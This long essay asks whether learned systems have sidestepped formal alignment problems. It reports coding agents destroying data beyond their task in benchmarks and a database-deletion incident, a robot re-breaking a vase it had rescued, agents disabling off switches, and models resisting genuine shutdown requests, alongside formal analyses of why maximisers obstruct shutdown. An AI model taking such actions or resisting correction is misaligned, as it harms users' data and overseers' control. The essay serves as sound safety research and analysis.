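The data argument also explains why translation did well so early, although it seems harder than parsing. People translate documents every day for their own reasons, so an engineer can collect millions of sentences with their translations. The Treebank needed annotators to draw its parse trees, because hardly anyone draws them otherwise.

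Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results, put more weight on computing power. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built what they knew about the subject into their programs, but a general method that could use more computing power eventually outperformed those programs. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers like building in their own knowledge, and doing so works in the short run.

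Sutton's argument leaves room for theory, though people often read it as a rejection of theory. His general methods were search and learning, and search succeeded in chess. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by examining some 200 million positions a second in the tree of moves that Shannon had described. The mathematical statement of the problem made this search possible. Programs that relied on human ideas about strategy did worse.

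Sutton's lesson also fits games better than language. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can produce as many examples as it needs by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned this way in 2017, without human games, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Rogers (2026) points out in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that developers of language models can generate extra examples of what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summaries and the patterns of the language have to keep coming from people. So language models depend on human knowledge as heavily as Cyc did, but nobody has to turn that knowledge into rules first.

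The trend could also stop. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* notes that AI has improved rapidly since Sutton wrote, but no known law of nature requires that improvement to continue.

Another explanation is that the theories people were looking for don't exist, at least in a form short enough for anyone to write down. This idea can be made precise using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a few lines of code will print them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be reproduced by a program much shorter than the list of results. Common sense would fall somewhere in between. It is full of patterns, but there are so many that even the shortest complete description would be enormous.

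An early 2026 comment on a post by the blogger Zack M. Davis (not the Ernest Davis of the common-sense tests) argues for this view with an example from software. The post, *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, is about the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models' character. The commenter compares TeX, a compact typesetting program, with Microsoft Windows and Office, which together have around 400 million lines of code. TeX can be small because its users have to learn its rules. Word's users want to put anything anywhere, as they could on paper, so its programmers had to provide for an endless variety of behaviour. The commenter used to agree with the computer scientist Alan Kay that all this code was bad design, but now thinks that software that adapts to people has to be about that big. On this view, a model of human writing has to be big for the same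 reason, and the only short description of it is the procedure that trains it.

The comparison between Word and language models is stronger than the arithmetic offered with it. The commenter notes that small GPT models have about 400 million parameters and doubts that the match with Word's lines of code is an accident. It almost certainly is, since a line of code is not a parameter, and language models range from about 100 million parameters to more than a trillion. Another reader objects that Word's programmers reuse a fairly small stock of simple ideas and add a lot of detail that matters only locally. An engineer can change one part of Word without knowing the rest. A third reader points out that researchers have found tidy mathematical structure even inside trained networks, such as in how GPT-2 represents the days of the week.

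Finding a short theory of common sense would prove that one exists, but proving that none exists would be very hard, because no general method can find the shortest program for a given output or confirm that a shorter one doesn't exist. The main evidence that common sense is messy is that many clever people spent decades looking for a short theory and didn't find one.

### What the successes had in common

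Parsing, translation, everyday questions and pictures of cats have several things in common besides the lack of a usable theory:

- There were plenty of examples, and the examples contained the answer. A French sentence printed beside its English translation contains it outright. In ordinary text, the answer to "What is the next word?" is the next word.
- People could recognise a right answer without being able to say what made it right. The Treebank's annotators knew where to attach "with the telescope" and never had to explain why.
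- Trials were cheap. Researchers could run a parser on the same test sentences as often as they liked, and a bad parse hurt nobody.
- Users could put up with errors. A traveller with a mistranslated menu still gets lunch.

The last of these helped learning more than people tend to notice. Bar-Hillel was probably right that the final ambiguities would take most of the effort. But a translator that handled most of the text was already useful, so companies could release it and use the revenue to fund the rest of the work over the following decades.

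Driving shows that deployment can be slow when errors are dangerous, even though examples are plentiful and most adults can recognise bad driving. In 2005 a car built at Stanford drove itself 132 miles across the desert and won a government prize. The public could not hail a driverless car until 2020, when Waymo opened its service in only part of the Phoenix metropolitan area. Engineers spent much of the intervening 15 years on situations that hardly ever happen.

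This list comes from looking back at what worked. No theory can yet predict from a problem's description whether it will be easier to solve by training a network or by writing code.

### Where theory won

Some problems that defeated one formal treatment yielded to a better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in his 2007 essay *Artificial Addition*. A burglar alarm goes off, so there was probably a burglar. Then the owner hears that there was a small earthquake nearby, which could also have set off the alarm, so there was probably no burglar. Yudkowsky recalls that dozens of nonmonotonic logics were once "awkwardly trying to capture" such changes of mind, and that Judea Pearl's work on graphical models handled them all at once.

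Default rules can lead to wrong conclusions when a program chains a rule from cause to effect with one from effect back to cause. If a programmer writes "when there is an earthquake, the alarm probably rings" and "when the alarm rings, there was probably a burglar", a simple program told of an earthquake will infer a burglar. The programmer can add an exception for earthquakes, but will then need others for cats, power cuts and everything else that sets off alarms.

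Pearl used probabilities instead, organised by a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here, arrows run from "burglar" and "earthquake" to "alarm". Suppose burglars come on 1% of nights and earthquakes on 0.1%, independently of each other, and that the alarm rings if either happens and never otherwise. Then:

- P(alarm) = 0.01 + 0.001 − (0.01 × 0.001) = 0.01099
- P(burglar, given the alarm) = 0.01 / 0.01099 = 0.91
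- P(burglar, given the alarm and an earthquake) = 0.01

The earthquake would have set off the alarm even without a burglar, so once the owner knows about it, the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary. The probability of a burglar drops from 91% to the usual 1%, without anyone having to write an exception for earthquakes.

The diagram also reduces how many numbers are needed. Giving a probability to every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts takes 2^30 − 1 numbers, about a billion. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, the diagram needs at most 30 × 2^3 = 240.

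Pearl's success suggests that a problem can have a theory even when work on that theory has stalled. Logicians had been missing a concept that patching their rules would not have supplied. But graphical models did not replace every nonmonotonic logic, and the Space Shuttle program was still using one in 2001. Unless a program can learn the facts and arrows in a graphical model, someone also has to choose them by hand, which is easy for a model of an alarm but infeasible for everything a child knows.

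In cryptography, mathematicians can state exactly why learning from examples fails. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of bits that no efficient program can tell apart from coin tosses. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), a blog post, outlines a theorem about any efficient program, learned or not, that assigns probabilities to the possible strings and never makes them too small. If such a program predicts the generator's output at least as well as someone who considers every string equally likely, then it must also be treating the strings as essentially equally likely. More training data won't help, because the theorem covers every such program, however it was made.

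The theorem assumes that the generator is secure, which cryptographers have good reasons to believe but generally can't prove. An AI system might find a weakness in a generator by studying its design, but that would be mathematics, and fitting a model to the generator's output would still fail.

The lack of a short theory can't be the whole reason that learning succeeded. Learning does well on English, which probably has no short description. But the output of a pseudorandom generator has a very short one, the generator's code and seed, and learning can't find it. The patterns also had to be ones that training could pick up gradually, with each small improvement reducing the error.

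The usual list of examples in these arguments also partly reflects hindsight, because it includes the formal approach's failures but omits successes that people no longer call AI. McCarthy complained that people stopped calling something AI as soon as it worked. The commenter on Davis's post recalls that people once counted compilers as AI research. A compiler translates a programming language into machine instructions, and it usually starts by parsing the program with a context-free grammar, the same tool that was so disappointing for English. The grammar works for programming languages because their designers can rule out ambiguity. Programs that do algebra with symbols, such as Maxima, also used to count as AI.

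Accounts of this history also tend to leave out the failures of learning. Researchers tried to evolve programs by random mutation, an approach McCarthy and Hayes had considered in 1969, but most random changes to a program break it. Neural networks gave disappointing results for decades, until researchers had enough data and fast enough hardware.

Suppose formal treatment stalled on 20 problems, and learning later handled six, a better theory handled four, and ten are still open. Someone who remembers only the six will think learning always succeeds where theory stalls, although it has done so in 30% of cases so far. These numbers are invented, and nobody can work out the real ones without a full list of the problems on which theory stalled.

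### Artificial addition

*Artificial Addition* is mainly a parable. Yudkowsky imagines people who can add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators contain tables of facts typed in by experts, and report an error for two hundred plus two hundred. To do better, some people want to store more facts. Others want a machine that learns from sets of apples, or one that understands ordinary language and can pick up sums "by exploring the Web". Someone has calculated, to the half hour, when computers will be powerful enough. Someone else suggests training neural networks, which could do arithmetic without their creators ever understanding how.

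Nobody in the parable tries to find out what addition is. Yudkowsky's moral was that people who don't understand a problem keep inventing workarounds for their ignorance, and that the workarounds never work. His criticism applied to the logicists too. The parable's calculators full of hand-typed facts sound a lot like Cyc, and in 2008 he wrote that traditional symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

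A 2023 reply, *The world where LLMs are possible*, observes that several of the proposals Yudkowsky mocked are more or less how developers built large language models (LLMs). Its author likes the essay and tries to explain where the metaphor went wrong. Arithmetic is much simpler than language, so learning language in order to do sums is a silly detour. But learning language is a sensible step towards intelligence, because language is a large part of intelligence and a civilisation's writings contain most of what it knows, including its advice on how to think. The author guesses that Yudkowsky expected intelligence to have a simple core, probably some form of Bayesian reasoning, that would be easier to build than language. The parable would have been apt if he was right, and the author allows that he still could be.

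The reply is clearly right about what machines could learn to do. Theorists also had reasons for scepticism that now look weaker. One of the essay's readers cited the standard result that a learner must limit its complexity to generalise, and wondered how a brain with around 10^12 synapses managed it. Neural networks with huge numbers of parameters have since been found to generalise well too.

But Yudkowsky was also making a point about aim when he compared trying things without understanding them to shooting blindfolded at a small, distant target. One reader replied that AI is a "William Tell target", meaning that a near miss could be terrible. Another answered that Tell must have practised on safer targets before he shot at the apple on his son's head. The two were already arguing about whether there would be a chance to practise. Language models show that people can build a very capable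 system without the missing insight, but not that they can hit whatever they aim at.

### The inference to alignment

People who think this history is encouraging for alignment usually have something like the following argument in mind:

1. For decades, researchers tried to formalise grammar, common sense and sensible action, and they did not find theories complete enough to build on.
2. Learned systems then produced much of the behaviour without those theories.
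3. This was possible because good thinking is messy, with a vast number of patterns that training can pick up and people can't write down.
4. What people want from an AI system is messy in the same way, so training can pick that up too.
5. The failure to formalise alignment is therefore no reason to think it out of reach, and learning is the most promising way to get it.

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, summarised the case for the third premise in an account of MIRI's disagreement with Paul Christiano. On this view, the details of good reasoning may be as hard to capture in simple rules as biology is. She cited the history of AI as evidence. Researchers had often tried to formalise an idealised version of how people do something, much as agent foundations does, and this had not always led to the most capable systems. Deep learning suggests that the best way for a machine to acquire good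 rules of reasoning is usually to learn them.

Taylor also explained MIRI's side. A subject can look messy until somebody finds the simple principle behind it, as happened with Pearl and the burglar alarm. And researchers who train a network to predict mathematics, for example, may get good predictions but remain just as confused about how to reason under uncertainty, because the network is a black box. She found all of these intuitions at least somewhat compelling.

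In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Daniel Dewey reviewed the part of agent foundations that tries to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making. Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant. He gave a 20% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build aligned AI if there were little other alignment research. Because he expected there to be other research, he lowered his estimate to about 10%.

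Dewey's main worry was that early advanced AI would not fit MIRI's formalisms. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also gave weight to outside experts. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI's papers, and their reviews, together with its advisers' opinions, suggested that the work had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical research.

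His alternative was to train machines on human reasoning, so that they learn to think in ways people demonstrate or approve of. A machine could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. The imitation wouldn't need to be perfect. Dewey borrowed Christiano's picture of a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviour around the ideal. A machine with even a vague grasp of people would know that they don't want to be killed or manipulated, and one that landed anywhere in the crater would ask what to do and gradually get closer to the centre.

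He called these arguments "pretty loose". He thought systems much more powerful than people might be harder to align if their reasoning was learned, and he was fairly sure that some failures would not show up in earlier, weaker systems. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of MIRI's kind of research, because almost nobody else would fund it.

Part of Dewey's forecast has held up. Language models learn much of their reasoning from human writing, and agent foundations has had little influence on how developers build them. But developers also use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for reaching the right result even if no one would endorse its steps. Davis worries in his post that a model's human-like moral reasoning might not continue to govern what it does as developers add capabilities this way. If it doesn't, the model's reasoning will no longer be the chain of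 approved steps that Dewey described.

Nate Soares replied to Dewey that the history of AI contains plenty of useful basic theory, citing Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Pearl. He compared the mistakes he feared to one made in the early 1970s by the designers of the C programming language, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice seemed small, but it was still causing security holes decades later.

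Soares's point is stronger than the usual account of learning suggests. The penalty −ln(p) used to train a language model comes from Shannon's information theory. Engineers managed without a theory of grammar, but they relied on a theory of learning. Alignment might likewise need a much better theory of what training produces, rather than a theory of human values. The success of language models doesn't count against developing such a theory, which is a different project from the one Dewey reviewed.

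Another reader complained that Christiano's approach might look more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano agreed that it had been discussed less, but replied that he had at least made it concrete enough to criticise, down to pseudocode, and that many of its problems would eventually arise in MIRI's approach too.

### A messy world is not a safer one

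Davis wrote in the prologue to *What Even Is This Timeline* that a serious alignment agenda would rest on a "deep mechanistic understanding of both intelligence and human values". A long comment on the post gives the bluntest version of the argument from history. The commenter thinks no such understanding is available, and has lost patience with people who believe all would be well if researchers had got further with an earlier kind of AI. The commenter argues that formal methods could not even get a robot to fetch a jug of milk, because nobody could write rules for turning a raw image of a kitchen into a description of the problem.

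Another reader replied that this ought to make everyone feel worse, because if intelligence really is an enormous heap of special cases, nobody can understand it well enough to safely let something smarter than people take over. The commenter answered that some routes to alignment don't require a precise understanding of the network, and expected guarantees to be looser than the ones engineers have for a rocket's path, such as showing that a system will end up "somewhere in this general region". The commenter didn't describe any of these routes in detail, but said they should write about some of them.

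The reply seems right to me only if "understanding" means reading the whole network, but even then it exposes a weakness in the argument.

 If the third premise is true, people have a good reason to use learned systems and also a much harder time checking them.

The fourth premise has another gap. A parser that has learned where phrases attach has learned its whole job, because people only want it to produce the parse. But a model can learn what people want, well enough to predict what they will write about it, and still not act on that knowledge. The history of grammar and common sense is good evidence that machines can acquire this kind of knowledge, but it is not much help in predicting how they will use it.

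Current models give more direct evidence about alignment than any analogy with parsing does. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, also from 2026, lowers its author's earlier estimate of the difficulty, mainly because of how language models turned out. The author rates the problem as harder than making steam engines safe and probably easier than the Apollo programme, guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done, and still doesn't expect it to be finished in time. Davis accepts in his prologue that track records are usually a better guide than philosophical arguments, but adds that the next model might be the dangerous one.

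### Clean problems and messy ones

Christiano gives another reason not to infer much from early failures. In an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he said that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within about ten years or provably impossible. Until someone proves a problem impossible, a few years without a solution are weak evidence that it is hard. If the clean versions of alignment are impossible, the real problem is probably messier and would take more organised effort, but messy problems tend to break down into many fairly easy tasks.

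Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the interview, agreed about clean problems but did not think AI risk was one, because nobody can state it without relying on intuitive ideas such as "optimisation" or "trying to do something". He thought it might therefore take longer to solve.

Ten years is optimistic even for precisely stated problems. Logicians took 22 years to get from McCarthy and Hayes's frame problem to Reiter's axiom. In more than 50 years, nobody has found a fast method for NP-hard problems or proved that there isn't one, though Taylor's summary of Christiano's view treats these problems as an exception. Shah's objection is more important, and it weakens both Christiano's case and the pessimists'. If nobody has stated the alignment problem precisely, then the failure to solve it formally mostly reflects how hard it is to state, just as it is hard to define a cat.

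The failure of formal attempts at alignment should only slightly change anyone's estimate of how hard it is in practice. Suppose formal attempts fail for 90% of the problems that are hard in practice and 75% of those that are easy in practice. Someone who starts out thinking alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy should then raise the probability that it is hard from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%, after learning that the formal attempts failed. These figures are made up, but any two high and similar percentages give much the same answer. The failure would be evidence that alignment is easy only if formal attempts failed more often on easy problems than on hard ones. We can't establish that from grammar and common sense, especially since people remember those examples partly because learning worked.

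## Have learned systems sidestepped any alignment problem first posed formally?

Parsing and common sense are only analogies for alignment, but alignment researchers have posed formal problems of their own. At least three are precise enough to compare with what trained systems now do: how to stop an agent from causing unintended damage, how to build an agent that lets people switch it off, and how to have reasonable uncertainty about mathematical claims.

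### Breaking vases

Suppose someone uses reinforcement learning to train a robot to carry a box across a room. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot has no reason to walk round a vase in its way. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but would then have to do the same for the lamp, the carpet and everything else the robot could damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) relates this difficulty to the frame problem, McCarthy and Hayes's problem of how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. The designer similarly wants the robot to leave things alone without having to list them.

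Krakovna and her colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, subtract a general penalty for changing the world. At each step the robot receives:

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing on its latest step, and β sets how much side effects matter. The distance d is "relative reachability", the average loss in how reachable each state is:

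d(current, baseline) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states x of the robot's world. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the robot can get from state s to state x, and 0 if it can't. Because of the "max", only losses of reachability count. A robot that has moved a chair can move it back, so it has lost nothing, but if it has smashed a vase, it can never return to a state in which the vase is whole.

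For a small example, let the robot stand in any of ten places, in a room with one vase that is either whole or broken. That makes 10 × 2 = 20 states. The short path to the goal takes four steps and knocks over the vase, and the long path takes six steps and doesn't. Before the vase breaks, the robot can reach all 20 states. Afterwards it can reach only the ten in which the vase is broken, so d = 10/20 = 0.5. If the robot gets 50 points for arriving, loses 1 point per step, and β is 10, the totals are:

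- Short path: 50 − 4 − (10 × 0.5) = 41
- Long path: 50 − 6 − (10 × 0) = 44

Without the penalty, the short path would score higher, 46 to 44. With the penalty, the robot walks around the vase, although nobody has told it anything about vases.

The same penalty lets a robot make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but an omelette requires it, and the reward can outweigh the penalty. The formula doesn't distinguish eggs from vases, though. If the long path were blocked, the robot in the example would break the vase and finish with a total of 41 points.

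Earlier methods had penalised any irreversible change by the same amount, so a robot that had broken one vase faced no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability does only slightly better. Breaking k vases removes a share 1 − 1/2^k of the states, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three, so the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. But the robot would then have to learn what people care about, which the general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

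The choice of baseline also matters. An obvious alternative is the state the world would be in if the robot had never done anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a vase on a conveyor belt that will smash when it reaches the end. The robot gets 50 points for lifting it off. If the robot had never acted, the vase would be broken, so the rescue counts as a departure from the baseline. In one version of the measure, states that take longer to reach count for less, and a state three steps away counts as 0.99^3 = 0.97 instead of 1. After the rescue, the states with a broken vase are a few steps further away, so the robot receives a small penalty on every remaining step. Letting the vase break would end these penalties, and the trained robots collected their 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt.

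Comparing only with the latest step removes this incentive, because the robot is penalized for each change only once. (The full method also looks ahead, to catch damage that happens later.) But this comparison has another flaw, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a car on a winding road. If the driver did nothing at any given moment, the car would crash. An agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

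These experiments took place in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Computing the exact measure requires the reachability of every state from every other, which is 400 pairs for the room with the vase. If an agent can keep or delete each of 100 files in a folder, the folder has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact measure is impractical outside gridworlds. They were also unsure whether human oversight could teach an agent a general habit of avoiding side effects, and expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable.

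### How much damage do agents do now?

Developers of language models relied on human text and feedback anyway. Their models now work as coding agents, which run commands and edit files on real computers without a list of every file to leave alone. The models have plainly learned that people don't want their data destroyed, but learning what people want doesn't ensure that a model will reliably act on it.

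In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do damage while completing a harmless task. They began with 200 ordinary scripting tasks. An AI model reworded each one slightly, leaving something unstated or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a program to detect one particular harm. A second model then attempted the task. If it failed the task or did no harm, the first model tried again, up to five times. The search produced 1,046 tasks, and AI judges picked the best 150. The idea of rewording harmless requests until something goes wrong comes from *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which applied it to agents that operate a desktop computer.

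In one example, a user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. Under the reworded request, running the script again should not add the same content twice. The agent satisfies this by emptying the first file, which the user never asked it to change.

Chen and colleagues then tested four agents stronger than any of the models used to build the test. On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks. But they completed the task and did the harm in 58.2% of all cases, and completed it without the harm in only 37.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of harm, 50.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, 72.0%.

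These are not the rates to expect in ordinary use, because every task in the set had already led a weaker model to do harm. Human reviewers also rejected four of a sample of 25 tasks, for example because the user might reasonably have expected the harm. On the other hand, each program checks for only one kind of harm and misses any others.

Other researchers chose their harmless tasks differently. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built 500 scenarios, each containing something the agent should leave alone. In one, the agent is asked to tidy a folder that contains rubbish, project files and the only copy of a company's passwords. Three of the four agents shown deleted the passwords. *SNARE* (2026) generated scenarios to provoke this kind of overreach. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, included 186 tasks in which there is no attacker and the request is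 reasonable, but a risky shortcut is available, such as resetting a whole database to fix one part of it. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks, most of them vague about what to do or what to do it to. For example, an agent might be asked to delete "the old one" when several things fit that description.

| Study | Harmless tasks | Share of runs with damage or unauthorised actions |
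|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 500 scenarios with something to leave alone | 10.8% on average; 0.2% to 27.7% by agent and model |
| *SNARE* | Scenarios generated to provoke overreach | 19.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 tasks on which a weaker model had done harm | 58.2% on average; 50.7% to 72.0% by agent |
| Ji and colleagues | 2,208 instructions, most of them vague | 55.8% to 67.8% of runs in which the agent acted |
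| Hu and colleagues | 186 tasks with a risky shortcut | 68.3% on average; 60.2% to 75.9% by model, leaving out runs in which the model was incapable |

The rates mostly reflect how hard the researchers looked for problems. Qu and colleagues' figure is probably the closest to ordinary work, but all of their scenarios contain a trap. Also, when a person rechecked a sample of runs, about a quarter of the flagged ones were false alarms.

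Their comparisons are more informative than their average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Anthropic's program Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. In a pilot with 76 scenarios, Claude Code running another model never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the prompt left this out. The gap shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the larger and more varied set. Even so, agents seem better at respecting written limits than at working out unwritten ones, and Krakovna and colleagues had wanted to make it unnecessary to write limits down.

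Having an AI agent ask permission before it acts is a useful precaution, but people get tired of answering. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. They also describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses depend on. An agent that was reportedly working on a test version of the system deleted the company's live database and its backups.

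Real settings also contain other people and unreliable tools. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) added up to four hazards to everyday tasks, including a request from someone other than the user and an error message that doesn't reveal whether an action worked. The average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. These rates don't measure damage, but a failed task can also cause damage, for example if an agent repeats a payment because it can't tell whether the first one went through.

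Training has achieved much more than relative reachability did, since trained agents can work on real computers and usually leave most of what they find there alone. But a slight change of wording can make even the best of them empty a file, so it is hard to say that they have sidestepped the side-effects problem.

### The shutdown button

A penalty for side effects can even work against an off switch. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the robot could disable a switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. Some versions of relative reachability allowed this because staying switched on kept all the robot's options open.

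Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already posed the off-switch problem formally in *Corrigibility*. They wanted an agent that tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Most of their analysis covers a simpler case, an agent with a shutdown button.

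The shutdown button is a problem for any agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 to the agent and being shut down is worth 0. There is a 50% chance that people will press the button, or 10% if the agent obstructs them. Leaving the button alone is then worth 50 and obstructing people is worth 90, so the agent obstructs them. If the designer instead makes shutdown worth 150, leaving the button alone is worth 125 and pressing it is worth 150, so the agent presses the button itself.

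Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, is meant to get the balance exactly right. It gives the agent a normal utility function, U_N, for when nobody presses the button, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, for when somebody does. It then adds compensation for whatever the agent expects to lose:

- If nobody presses the button: U = U_N
- If somebody presses it: U = U_S + E[U_N, given no press] − E[U_S, given a press]

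E is the expected value. With the original numbers, the compensation is 100 − 0 = 100, so obstructing people, pressing the button and leaving it alone are all worth 100. If the first two take any effort, the agent leaves the button alone. Once somebody presses it, the compensation is fixed, so the agent can only gain more utility by scoring well on U_S, which means shutting down properly.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, lists three things such a switch needs. The agent must not want to prevent anyone from pressing it, must not want to cause anyone to press it, and must want to keep it working even if the agent can modify itself. Indifference meets the first two requirements but not the third, because an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the switch has no reason to repair it or to make sure that any helper programs it starts will also stop.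 *Human Control* (2023) defines the shutdown problem in a way that separates the agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and all its subagents have actually shut down.

The compensation also distorts the agent's plans. It cancels out everything that happens after a press, so the agent chooses as if nobody will ever press the button. The agent might take apart a machine that somebody needs in the morning, even if the agent will probably be switched off before it can put the machine back together.

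Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal met all their conditions, "leaving this simple problem in corrigibility wide-open". Researchers also hoped that an agent unsure of what people want would treat a press of the shutdown button as information and defer to whoever pressed it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) showed that such an agent may ignore the button if its designers have made a mistake about the values it should consider. The paper also left open the problem of finding a satisfactory version of utility indifference.

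*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) explains some of the difficulty. It considers agents that maximise the total of a single reward, in settings where they can either shut down for a reward of 0 or tamper with the reward and forever receive more than twice the maximum available without tampering. It proves that no single reward function meets all of the 2015 conditions in every such setting. The proof rules out one natural design but does not show that corrigibility is impossible.

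In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published three theorems about shutdown buttons. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the first. It applies to an agent that has consistent preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, for instance), plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. It might leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

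The theorems also show a trade-off, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises. A useful agent discriminates among its options and is patient enough to work towards distant results, but both qualities can give it more reason to manipulate the button, even if it has to give something up to do so. Thornley's own proposal is to train agents that have no preference about when they are shut down but still prefer better results to worse ones when the timing is the same. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to reduce performance heavily, and that the case for accepting this loss needs more support. For example, an agent's goals might include respecting what people want, and avoiding shutdown could then conflict with those goals.

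Thorstad also describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than drop it, but prefers to drop it once told to. An agent could likewise prefer finishing its task to stopping, yet prefer stopping when told to. These preferences explain obedience, but they don't keep the agent from avoiding the command, just as the dog might learn to stay out of earshot. Ruling that out requires the agent to object to tampering in itself, and Thornley's theorem assumes that it doesn't.

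Developers try to train models that don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains in ordinary English, rather than specifying a utility function, why Claude should not undermine people's legitimate efforts to oversee, correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Claude may disagree openly, but it should not resist by lying or by sabotage. If the training works, the theorem doesn't predict that the model will resist.

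Some models have nevertheless resisted shutdown in tests. The most recent results, from October 2026, are in *ShutdownMod*, by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley. Seven models combined failed to comply with 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of shutdown requests in three settings. The highest failure rate for any model was 11.7%, for the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 0.3%.

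Those rates hold when the agent can check that the request is genuine. Without a way to check, every model did worse in at least one setting, and Claude Fable 5 went from 0% to 23.0% in one. Some of this is reasonable caution, since an agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. The models that complied most readily with genuine requests also tended to be the easiest for an impostor to stop. But some agents confirmed a request was genuine and still carried on, sometimes explaining that they wanted to finish their work.

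So training has largely sidestepped one part of corrigibility, stopping when told, at least for current models and as far as a low failure rate in tests can establish it. Soares and colleagues also wanted an agent to repair a broken shutdown button and make sure that its successors had one, and the October tests did not cover either requirement.

### Betting on unproved theorems

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must give every theorem a probability of 1 and every false statement a probability of 0, including those that nobody has settled. But the sensible probability that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7 is about 10%, even though the digit is already fixed. MIRI included this problem, called logical uncertainty, in its agenda because a machine that reasons about a complicated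 program, such as itself, usually can't work out everything the program will do.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Nate Soares, Jessica Taylor and two colleagues at MIRI published a solution in *Logical Induction*. They imagine a market that sells shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, so its price acts as a probability. Every day a theorem prover publishes a few more theorems, and traders buy and sell. The traders are all the programs that can choose their trades reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A logical inductor is a way of setting prices that no such trader can exploit.

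Suppose a market prices shares at 30 cents, and each share pays $1 if a particular distant digit of π is a 7. A trader can sell 1,000 shares, each on a different digit, for $300. About 100 of the digits will be 7s, so the trader pays out about $100 and keeps about $200, and it can repeat this with more digits forever. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle at around 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better than chance.

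Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing a procedure that simulates more and more traders and sets each day's prices so that the traders can't profit together. They also proved that each statement's price eventually settles, and that in the limit the prices obey logic and the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the market learns to price them near $1 as they come up, even if the theorem prover will take far longer to prove them. A mathematician does something similar when recognising a familiar pattern.

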